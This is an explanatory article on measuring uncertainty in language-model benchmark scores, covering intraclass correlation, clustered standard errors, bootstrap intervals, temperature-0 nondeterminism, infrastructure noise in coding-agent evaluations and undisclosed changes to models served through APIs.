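Under one prompt, each model has 495 answers, five for each of 99 problems. The pooled interval mentioned earlier treats these answers as independent. Zhou and colleagues found that, for the median model, this interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for these 99. Both errors follow from the ICC, which had a median of 0.744.

Five answers to one problem form a group in which every pair has the same correlation, so the previous section's formula for that case applies. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer, it rearranges to give the group's mean a variance of

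$$\frac{\sigma^2}{R}\left[1+(R-1)\rho\right]$$

The square bracket is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces it to Kish's work on survey sampling. With five answers per problem and an ICC of 0.744, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98. Its square root is 1.99, close to the measured 2.05. The 495 answers provide about as much evidence about new problems as 124 independent answers would.

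For the fixed set, the pooled interval is instead too wide because it counts lasting differences in difficulty as noise. It uses a variance of $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)/(NR)$, but the correct variance is $\sigma_w^2/(NR)$. The first is $1/(1-\rho)$, or 3.91, times the second, so the interval is $\sqrt{3.91} \approx 1.98$ times too wide. The two errors happen to be almost equal because there are five answers per problem and the ICC is near 0.75. With 20 answers per problem, the pooled interval would be 3.9 times too narrow for new problems and 2.0 times too wide for the fixed set.

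| Model | Score | ICC | 95% interval width, these 99 problems | Pooled | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 4.1 points | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 4.4 points | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 1.9 points | 8.4 | 18.6 |

Zhou and colleagues also simulated datasets resembling the results of three of their models, to see how often each "95%" interval contained the true accuracy. The pooled interval contained the true accuracy on new coding problems 60% to 72% of the time. The fixed-set interval, which corresponds to an SE across reruns, contained the true accuracy on the fixed set 91% to 95% of the time, but the true accuracy on new problems only 12% to 48% of the time.

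According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis runs the 40 hardest problems of CritPt, a physics benchmark, five times and averages all 200 attempts. Pooling the attempts gives the same score as averaging by problem first, because every problem has the same number of attempts. But a binomial interval that treats them as 200 independent trials would be too narrow for performance on new problems. At an ICC of 0.744, the 200 attempts would give about as much information as 50 independent ones.

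### Clustered standard errors and the two-level bootstrap

A clustered standard error accounts for correlation within groups of answers. Suppose a model attempts four problems five times each and solves them 5, 5, 4 and 0 times, for a score of 14 out of 20, or 70%. Each correct answer is 0.3 above the mean and each wrong one is 0.7 below it. These deviations sum to 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −3.5 within the four problems, and the squares of those sums add up to 17. Dividing 17 by the square of the number of answers, 400, and taking the square root gives a clustered standard error of 0.206, or about 21 percentage points. Treating the 20 answers as independent gives about 10.

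The order of the steps matters because squaring a sum also produces the products of different answers to the same problem, which reflect the correlation between them. If the answers were unrelated, these products would cancel on average and the result would be close to the ordinary SE. When each problem has the same number of answers, the clustered SE equals the SE found by averaging the answers to each problem and applying the usual formula to the four averages, except that the clustered SE divides by $N$ instead of $N-1$.

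The example uses four problems to keep the arithmetic short, but that is far too few in practice. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) examines how intervals built from such standard errors fail on small benchmarks.

The same calculation works for groups of related questions. MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions in 250 groups, each containing one problem in several languages. Miller found that accounting for these groups raised the SE from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That is a design effect of 3.5, which for groups of ten implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. If someone also repeats the benchmark, each group should contain all repeats of every version of a problem.

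Another option is a random-intercept model, which gives each group its own shift up or down and assumes that the correlation within groups is the same for all of them. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that the model's SE can differ from the clustered SE when the correlation is stronger in some groups than in others. A clear difference between the two SEs is a sign that the equal-correlation assumption is wrong.

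The two-level bootstrap reaches a similar interval by simulation. For one model, Zhou and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Draw 99 problems at random from the 99, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, draw five answers at random from its five, again with replacement.
3. Average the 495 answers.
4. Repeat the procedure 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the ends of the interval.

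Resampling the problems simulates building another benchmark of the same kind, while resampling the answers simulates rerunning the model. Comparisons between models have to use the same resampled problems for every model, so that the effect of problem difficulty they share cancels out.

Redrawing only the answers gives an interval for the fixed set of problems. Redrawing only the problems gives nearly the same interval as redrawing both, because each problem's average already includes the random variation in its five answers. Redrawing the answers as well counts some of that variation twice, which widened the simulated intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%. The extra width helped in this case, as the two-level intervals contained the true value 94.9% to 95.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% to 94.8% for intervals that redrew only problems.

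### What more runs can improve

When Zhou and colleagues ranked the 16 models by score, the bootstrap could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level. The three pairs it did separate were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart. Among the other 12, the largest gap was 5.5 points, between Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus.

That conclusion applies to new problems. On these 99 problems, the difference between the two models has an SE of 1.6 points, calculated from their within-question variances, so the 5.5-point gap is about 3.5 SEs. The reruns are good evidence that Flash-Lite does better on this set, but the set is too small to show that it does better on recent LeetCode problems in general.

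More reruns would not settle the general question, because they shrink only $\sigma_w^2/R$. Even an unlimited number can reduce the variance of a model's score by at most a factor of $1+\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, which had a median of 1.34 across models. Interval width scales with the square root of the variance, so the median model's interval can shrink by at most $1-1/\sqrt{1.34}$, or 14%, and five runs already shrink it by about 11%. The limit ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. It is low because, on average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems.

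If new questions cost nothing, it is therefore better to add questions than repeats. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) consider a budget of 400 answers where the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance. Asking 100 questions four times each gives an SE 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each.

Good new questions are expensive, though. If each costs $c_p$ to produce and each answer costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of repeats is

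$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

On their data, repeats become worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five repeats are best when it costs about 88 times as much. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs whatever the cost ratio. A single run cannot separate the two variances, because their total is $\mu(1-\mu)$ however it is split between them.

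The 14% limit applies to one model's score. Reruns can reduce the SE of a difference between two models by much more, because pairing the scores by question cancels most of the shared difficulty and leaves largely random variation in the answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that between-question noise in the difference was typically less than half the within-question noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth of the within-question noise, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the SE of the difference to about a quarter of its single-run value. Reruns may therefore help a developer a lot in testing whether a change improved a model, even if they would barely narrow the interval around the model's leaderboard score.

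### Averaging repeats before a significance test

Treating repeats as independent also makes significance tests unreliable. Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect whether compressing a model, or otherwise making it cheaper to run, had made it worse. Their basic test uses only the questions that one version of the model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of these.

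Suppose the original wins 12 of 20 disagreements. If the two models were equally good, the original would win at least 12 about 25% of the time, so this is weak evidence that it is better. Now suppose someone repeats the benchmark ten times at a temperature so low that every answer stays the same. Counting all the repeats gives 120 wins in 200 disagreements, and the calculated chance falls to about 0.3%. The repeats add no new information, but enough of them would make any lead look significant.

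The remedy is to average the repeats of each question first, so each question contributes one difference between the models. Kübler and colleagues then use a permutation test. For each question, they swap the two models' averages with probability one half, which should make no systematic difference if the models are equally good. They repeat this many times and count the share of rounds with a drop at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, the chance of such a drop if the models are equally good.

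They tried this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with 24 answers to each question from GPQA and a mathematics competition. An unchanged rerun scored 0.5 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.76). Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000 lowered its score by 7.0 points, with a p-value of 0.00001, the lowest possible with 100,000 rounds.

### Other benchmarks and settings

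The median ICC of 0.744 comes from one benchmark at one temperature. Zhou and colleagues point out that this temperature, 0.3, is below the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies that sample many attempts. A higher temperature would probably raise the within-question variance by making answers more random. A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would also have more of this variance for reruns to average out. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at the same temperature on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 47% of the questions gave the same result every time, compared with 80% on LeetCode. However, ten attempts allow more chances for a change than the five on LeetCode.

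Mustahsan and colleagues found ICCs from 0.30 to 0.77, mostly with 64 attempts per question, on two benchmarks for models that search the web or use other tools. The lowest was for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA tasks, of which it solved 6.6%. With so many attempts per question, pooling them would make the error bars much too narrow. For example, GPT-5 scored 77.3% on 50 questions from FRAMES, a retrieval benchmark, with an ICC of 0.50. The pooled formula in the paper's recommendations would give an interval of ±1.5 points, but the paper's results report ±8.5 points, which matches a calculation from question averages.

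A gain in accuracy can be trustworthy without a rise in the ICC, which they also argue is necessary. The ICC depends on the questions as well as on the model's consistency, so it can fall when all the questions are similarly easy for a better model. The SE of the difference is the proper guide to whether a gain is real.

All these calculations assume that repeated answers to a question are independent once the question is fixed. Zhou and colleagues could test this only in part, because they sent the five requests for each problem in one batch and do not know the order in which the provider handled them. Average pass rates for the five request numbers differed by at most 0.8 points under the detailed prompt and 1.4 under the minimal one, no more than chance would produce. Neither this check nor a comparison of neighbouring request numbers could detect drift over the hours a batch takes, or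 a provider returning the same stored answer all five times. Stored answers would push the within-question variance towards zero and the ICC towards 1, so an ICC as high as Qwen-Turbo's 0.95 could come partly from stored answers rather than from the model's own consistency. To test for such effects, Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the repeats.

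## Do runs on shared machines vary independently?

Repeated answers may not vary independently on shared hardware. If an overloaded server cuts off answers to dozens of questions in one run, error bars calculated from individual answers are too short. If a badly configured server lowers the scores of every run in an afternoon, the standard error calculated from run scores is also too small.

Much of the variation between runs has a more ordinary source, which remains even at temperature 0.

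### Different answers at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a model always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest probability. The probabilities can vary slightly because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most language models keep more digits, but their results also depend on the order of addition.

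Blackwell and colleagues suspected that the order of additions varies because processors finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) rejects that explanation. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets the same result to the last bit, and generating text normally involves no step that depends on which processor finishes first. The order changes with the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, because GPU programs split up their sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would give the same answers to the same combination of requests, but no single user can control that combination.

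Rounding changes the text only where two tokens nearly tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes, and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but almost none near 0 or 1. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once a different token is chosen, the model continues from different text and the answers diverge. When Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

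All 1,000 answers were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Such software is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. Two widely used programs for serving models now offer a mode that does this, according to vLLM's *Batch invariance* and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

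A score can be the same on every run and still be imprecise. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an SD of 9.15 points across set-ups when the calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With the 32-bit format FP32, all 12 accuracies were the same. But greater numerical precision only makes near-ties between tokens resolve the same way on every set-up. The score still depends on which way those ties happened to fall, and an SD of zero doesn't measure that source of variation. A laboratory that always used one set-up with identical batches would also get an SD of zero in BF16, even though another laboratory's score could easily be nine points away.

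### Noise in single questions and shifts in a whole run

When a near-tie is resolved differently, an answer may change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Nothing obvious pushes all the changes in a run in the same direction, so this noise may well be close to independent across questions, and most of it cancels out in the score.

A run-level effect raises or lowers the results of many questions together. If its SD is $\tau$, the variance of a run's score is

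$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{run score})=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}+\tau^2$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the within-question variance and $N$ the number of questions. With $\sigma_w^2=0.07$, the noise from single questions gives an SD of 1.2 points on 500 questions and 0.4 points on 5,000. A run-level effect of 1 point stays at 1 point however long the benchmark is.

If run-level effects are independent across runs, the SD of the run scores includes them, and dividing that SD by the square root of the number of runs still gives a correct SE. Error bars computed from the variance of each question omit these effects. Wang's simulation favoured the per-question method but contained no run-level effects.

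*ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable reasoning systems are, splits the variance of results on single questions into its sources. Differences between repeats account for 0.6% of the variance when the study compares models and 1.2% when it compares reasoning strategies. Even shares this small can matter, because averaging over questions doesn't shrink a run-level effect. If single answers have a variance of 0.25, the most that right-or-wrong grading allows, 0.6% of it corresponds to a $\tau$ of 3.9 points. But independent answers also give runs slightly different averages, so some of the 0.6% would appear by chance even without run-level effects, and the percentage alone can't show whether whole runs shift.

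### A dispersion test on coding agents

A better test compares the variation in run scores with the variation expected if the questions are independent. This requires many runs of the same system. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports repeated runs of three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, graded by automated tests. Each model worked through two agent programs, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which let it run commands and edit files. Each combination of model and program had ten runs at temperature 0 and ten at a recommended higher temperature, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

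The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the group. Temperature 0 never reduced the SD and often came with a larger one. In one example, two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

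The expected variance follows from two success rates. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@2 the chance that at least one of two does. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$, two independent attempts both fail with probability $(1-p_i)^2$, so for that question

$$\text{pass@2}-\text{pass@1}=\left[1-(1-p_i)^2\right]-p_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

This is the variance of a single answer to the question. Its average over all questions is $\sigma_w^2$, so if the questions vary independently,

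$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{run score})=\frac{\text{pass@2}-\text{pass@1}}{N}$$

The variance of a run's score also includes the covariance between the scores on every pair of questions. The formula omits these covariances, so an observed variance well above the formula's value suggests that scores on different questions tend to rise and fall together from run to run.

The observed SD will sometimes exceed the expected SD by chance alone. With ten runs, nine times the ratio of observed to expected variance roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. The observed SD must therefore be at least $\sqrt{16.9/9}=1.37$ times the expected SD for the excess to be significant at the 5% level.

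Bjarnason and colleagues do not carry out this test or print pass@2, but their charts give pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and pass^5 (five successes in five) for 11 of the 12 groups. These figures are enough to bound pass@2 minus pass@1. For a problem that a model solved once or nine times in ten runs, that difference is 0.20 times the gap between pass@5 and pass^5. For a problem it solved five times, the factor is 0.28, and for all other cases it lies between these values. For example, DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0 has a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The gap of 0.374 puts $\sigma_w^2$ between 0.075 and 0.105. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives an expected SD of 1.22 to 1.45 points, compared with an observed SD of 1.5.

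| Model and agent program | Temperature | Mean score | Observed SD | Expected SD | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 | 0.95–1.13 | 0.62–0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.21–1.44 | 0.98–1.15 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 1.22–1.45 | 1.04–1.23 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 1.04–1.23 | 0.89–1.06 |
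| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 1.38–1.63 | 0.92–1.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 0.94–1.11 | 1.08–1.28 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.19–1.41 | 1.27–1.51 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.08–1.27 | 0.79–0.93 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 0 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.03–1.21 | 1.24–1.46 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 1.07–1.26 | 1.27–1.50 |
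| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 1.40–1.65 | 1.03–1.22 |

Runs above temperature 0 show no sign of a run-level effect. All five groups are below the 1.37 line, and their scores vary about as much as they would if the questions were independent.

The results at temperature 0 are less clear. Three groups are below the line even at the top of their range, while the ranges of the other three include it. A beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, fits the success rates published for these last three fairly well. With that distribution, the factor is about 0.24 and their SDs are 33% to 37% above expectation, which is at or just short of significance. If the beta distribution is assumed for all six temperature-0 groups, their observed variances average 1.46 times the expected ones, which would happen about one time in 60 if questions were independent.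 This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the idea of separating the groups by temperature came from looking at the results. For all 11 groups together, the chance is about 7%.

If the excess at temperature 0 is real, a run-level effect with an SD of about 0.8 points would explain it. Less consistent answers would not explain it, because the noise in single questions hardly changed: for Qwen3-32B and Devstral-2, the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 at temperature 0 is within 5% of its value at the higher temperature. Server conditions may have differed between runs, but the cause cannot be identified from the scores.

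The test is also weak with only ten runs. A run-level effect as large as the question noise would double the variance, but the test would detect it only about half the time. With 50 runs, an SD 16% above expectation would be significant.

By the same reasoning, the 12 set-ups that Yuan and colleagues compared may not be independent. With 30 independent questions, the expected SD cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.13 points, and it reaches that value only if the model has a 50% chance of solving each question. The SD of 9.15 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is about at that limit, although the model probably solves some questions nearly always and others almost never. Something about the set-ups may therefore have shifted the results on many questions together. But an SD from 12 values is uncertain by about 21%, and this was the largest of the four models' SDs, so chance could also explain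 it.

### Resource limits and passing faults

An agent's score depends on both the machine it works on and the server that runs the model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. Each task runs in a container, an isolated software environment with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports results for one Claude model under six levels of resource limits. When the system shut down any container that exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% failed this way, and the score was 6 points higher.

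The drop in errors explains only part of that gain. With three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. Agents could then succeed with wasteful methods, such as installing large software packages before writing any code, which made the benchmark easier.

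Anthropic also ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each at each of several memory levels. The score rose with every increase in memory, and the total rise between the recommended amount and five times that amount was 1.54 points. If the within-question variance was between 0.07 and 0.12, as in many of the groups above, the standard error of that difference on these problems is 0.8 to 1.0 points. The steady rise makes a real effect plausible, but the size of the difference alone doesn't establish one.

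A resource limit that stays the same in every run creates a fixed bias. Ten Terminal-Bench runs under strict limits can give a correct SE for performance under those limits, but their scores can't be used to detect that looser limits would add 6 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* makes the same distinction for temperature and scoring method, and recommends either averaging over several designs or reporting how much the result depends on the choice.

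Epoch AI found both persistent and temporary errors when it ran open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. Amazon Bedrock did not receive gpt-oss-120b's reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Other providers cut off answers at a shorter length than they advertised. A rerun through the same provider would repeat those errors. Rate limits (refusals caused by too many requests) and timeouts, however, are likely to vary with traffic. In this comparison, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if it still failed, so a busy period could lower a whole run's score.

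Suppose a model solves 60% of 500 tasks when nothing goes wrong, and faults spoil 1% of the tasks in most runs but 6% in one run out of five. The bad runs then score 3 points lower than the others, which gives a run-level SD of 1.2 points. Question noise also has an SD of 1.2 points when $\sigma_w^2=0.07$, so the combined SD is 1.7 points. If bad runs occur independently, the usual SE accounts for them correctly. Faults also lower the mean score by 1.2 points, and no SE corrects for that if the goal is to measure the model without faults.

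### A floor under the error of one session

Bad runs may not occur independently. Anthropic reports that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because traffic affects how fast the service responds, but it has not measured the effect. If the effect is real, ten runs on the same busy afternoon would be affected in similar ways.

Call a group of runs under the same conditions a session. Let $\tau_s$ be the SD of the effect that all runs in a session share, and $s$ the SD of single runs within a session. If someone divides $n$ runs equally among $S$ sessions with independent effects, the variance of the overall mean is

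$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{\tau_s^2}{S}+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

If all runs share one session, they are equally correlated, as in the earlier case, and the variance of their mean cannot fall below $\tau_s^2$. Suppose that $s$ is 1.5 points, which is typical of the coding agents above, and that $\tau_s$ is 1 point, an invented figure. Ten runs in one session have a true SE of 1.11 points, but the usual formula gives 0.47. With 100 runs in that session, the usual formula gives 0.15, while the true SE is still 1.01. Ten runs spread over ten sessions have a much lower true SE of 0.57, and the usual formula is then correct.

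The dispersion test uses only the distances between runs, so it cannot detect a session effect. The coding agents' results therefore don't show how far a whole set of ten runs might be from the model's average under other conditions.

Comparisons between models have a minimum SE too. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if runs are independent and the SD is 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point improvement with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes 36 runs of each agent. If each agent had its own session with a $\tau_s$ of 1 point, the difference between their means would have an SE of at least 1.41 points, so no number of runs in those sessions would be enough. Running both agents side by side would help, because a shift that affected them equally would cancel. For public coding benchmarks, Anthropic suggests running at several times of day and on several days.

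### Cached answers, reused seeds and leftover files

Runs can also depend on each other when one reuses something from another. In the simplest case, a provider or test program returns stored answers from the first run, so ten runs contain only one real run and their SD is zero.

Reused seeds can have the same effect. In the current version of vLLM, the seed defaults to 0, so restarting the program and repeating a benchmark can give the same answers even above temperature 0. Partial reuse is harder to notice. If ten runs use five seeds twice each and runs with the same seed are identical, the mean is only as precise as the mean of five runs, and the usual SE is too small by a factor of 1.5. The dispersion test also fails to detect this problem, because copied answers reduce the variation within each question and the variation between run scores by the same proportion, so their ratio stays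 near 1.

Rounding errors can hide a reused seed by making its runs differ. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models at temperature 0.7 and compared average scores across six set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME'24, the average of 64 runs was the same on all six in FP32, which suggests that the set-ups used the same seeds. In BF16, the averages had an SD of 0.18 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute such variation largely to limited numerical precision and warn that it inflates estimates of a model's own uncertainty. But the FP32 averages would also have varied with fresh seeds, so some of the BF16 spread may replace sampling noise that the shared seeds had suppressed.

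Agents create a further risk because they modify their surroundings, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. If nobody resets the container, a later run may find a solution that an earlier one left behind, or fail because old files have filled the disk. An agent that keeps its memory between runs may also repeat an earlier success or mistake. As leftovers build up, they can make scores rise or fall steadily across runs even though the model and the questions stay the same. Starting each run in a fresh container with an empty memory prevents this.

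## Does a deployed model stay the same while it is being measured?

A fresh container removes what earlier runs left behind, but it doesn't prevent changes on the provider's side. Evaluators usually reach commercial models through an API (application programming interface), which returns an answer without revealing which weights, software or hardware produced it. The provider may replace or modify the model, with or without an announcement. The serving system may develop a temporary fault. Answer quality may also follow a daily or weekly cycle, for instance because servers are busier at some hours.

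### Effects on the mean and the SD

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% and the noise in single runs has an SD of 1.5 points.

If the provider swaps in a weaker model after six of ten runs and accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, the expected mean over all ten runs is 67.6%, with an SD of about 3.4 points. That mean is 3.6 points too high for the model now in service, although the usual standard error (SD/√10) is only 1.1 points.

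A fault can be harder to notice. If a tenth of all requests go to a misconfigured server where the model scores 40%, every run loses about 3 points and the mean drops to 67. The SD stays near 1.5, so it doesn't reveal the fault. A fault that affects only some runs also raises the SD, as the busy periods did in the earlier example.

Now suppose accuracy follows a daily sine wave around 70, with an amplitude of 3 points. A sine wave with amplitude $A$ has a variance of $A^2/2$, which is 4.5 here. Twenty-four hourly runs would have an SD of about 2.6, but the highs and lows cancel in the mean, so the mean's true SE is 0.31 points. The usual formula gives 0.54, which is too large. Ten runs close to the best hour would have an SD of only 1.5 and a mean almost 3 points too high.

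### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison of versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. On one task, judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% between March and June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

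Some of these differences are clearly larger than rerun noise. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions on an opinion survey differently from the March version. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

It is less clear that GPT-4 became less capable. The original prime test used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4's accuracy on it fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model can fail such a test by changing its default guess. They found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and concluded that the model's behavior had changed but not its ability.

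Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which gave the results above. The objection is right that the June version called almost every number composite. But a model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on the balanced test, so the March version's 84% must reflect more than a default answer. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version gave in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version's answers averaged four characters. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Much of the drop therefore came from the June version no longer following the instruction. This is a change in behavior, but it matters just as much to someone using the same prompt.

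The grading rule can reverse the direction of a measured change. On 50 easy LeetCode problems, the site's judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which kept the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% and the March version still solved 52%.

Willison (2023), a software developer, doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and suspected that users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He was more concerned that OpenAI changed its models without release notes.

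The comparison shows what can happen when someone measures a model under an undated name while the provider switches versions. It used two separately dated versions, so it doesn't show that either one changed after its release.

### Monitoring models that should not change

Providers offer dated snapshots so that users can keep the same model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked whether models served over APIs stay the same by monitoring 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. An endpoint here is one model as served by one provider.

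Chauvin and colleagues sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens). Log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers averaged each token's over 24 hourly replies and compared the averages with those of the next 24. They flagged a change only if the average difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 SDs above its recent mean.

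They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, which many companies serve because anyone can download the weights. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, ranging from none at OpenAI, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek to 2.2 at Fireworks. At the average rate, a one-day evaluation has about a 1 in 400 chance of spanning such a change, and a month-long one has a 7% chance. At Fireworks's rate, the chance for a month is 17%.

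OpenAI's record covers 19 endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring and shows no changes. If changes occur independently, the true rate could still be up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, at 95% confidence.

No provider confirmed a specific change. Lambda and Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that they could not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware, and it works only where the provider returns log probabilities. On OpenRouter, which gives access to models from more than 60 providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

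A flagged change may also have no visible effect on a benchmark score. Chauvin and colleagues tested their method on altered copies of five open models, including some with part of their weights removed. The one-token test reliably detected the removal of about one weight in 1,000, while a test using 100 algebra questions required the removal of about one in 16. In one of the 37 live cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change in how the system converts numbers to text.

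The question-by-question test that Kübler and colleagues use can show whether a change made a model worse. They reduced the numerical precision of Llama 3.1 8B's attention calculations and of its stored intermediate results, which is a common way to cut costs. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.00002. A provider could make such a change without announcing it, and an evaluator whose runs have an SD of 1.5 points would be unlikely to notice the drop in the run scores.

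Cost has limited this kind of monitoring. DailyBench, which Chauvin and colleagues cite, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin and colleagues' method costs about $0.14 a year for hourly requests to one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) continues the research on cheap detection, treating the problem as a test of whether a model's parameters are the same as at the start, for a user with no inside access.

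These results make it very likely that providers change models without notice, especially open-weight models served by third parties. They provide no evidence that OpenAI changes its dated snapshots without notice. The monitoring was done in 2025, so it can't show how often providers change models today.

### Faults that come and go

A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay the same. Modified system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) reached users of Grok on the social network X three times in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI, Grok's developer, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third. Epoch AI found more ordinary examples, such as timeouts and shortened answers, when it compared providers.

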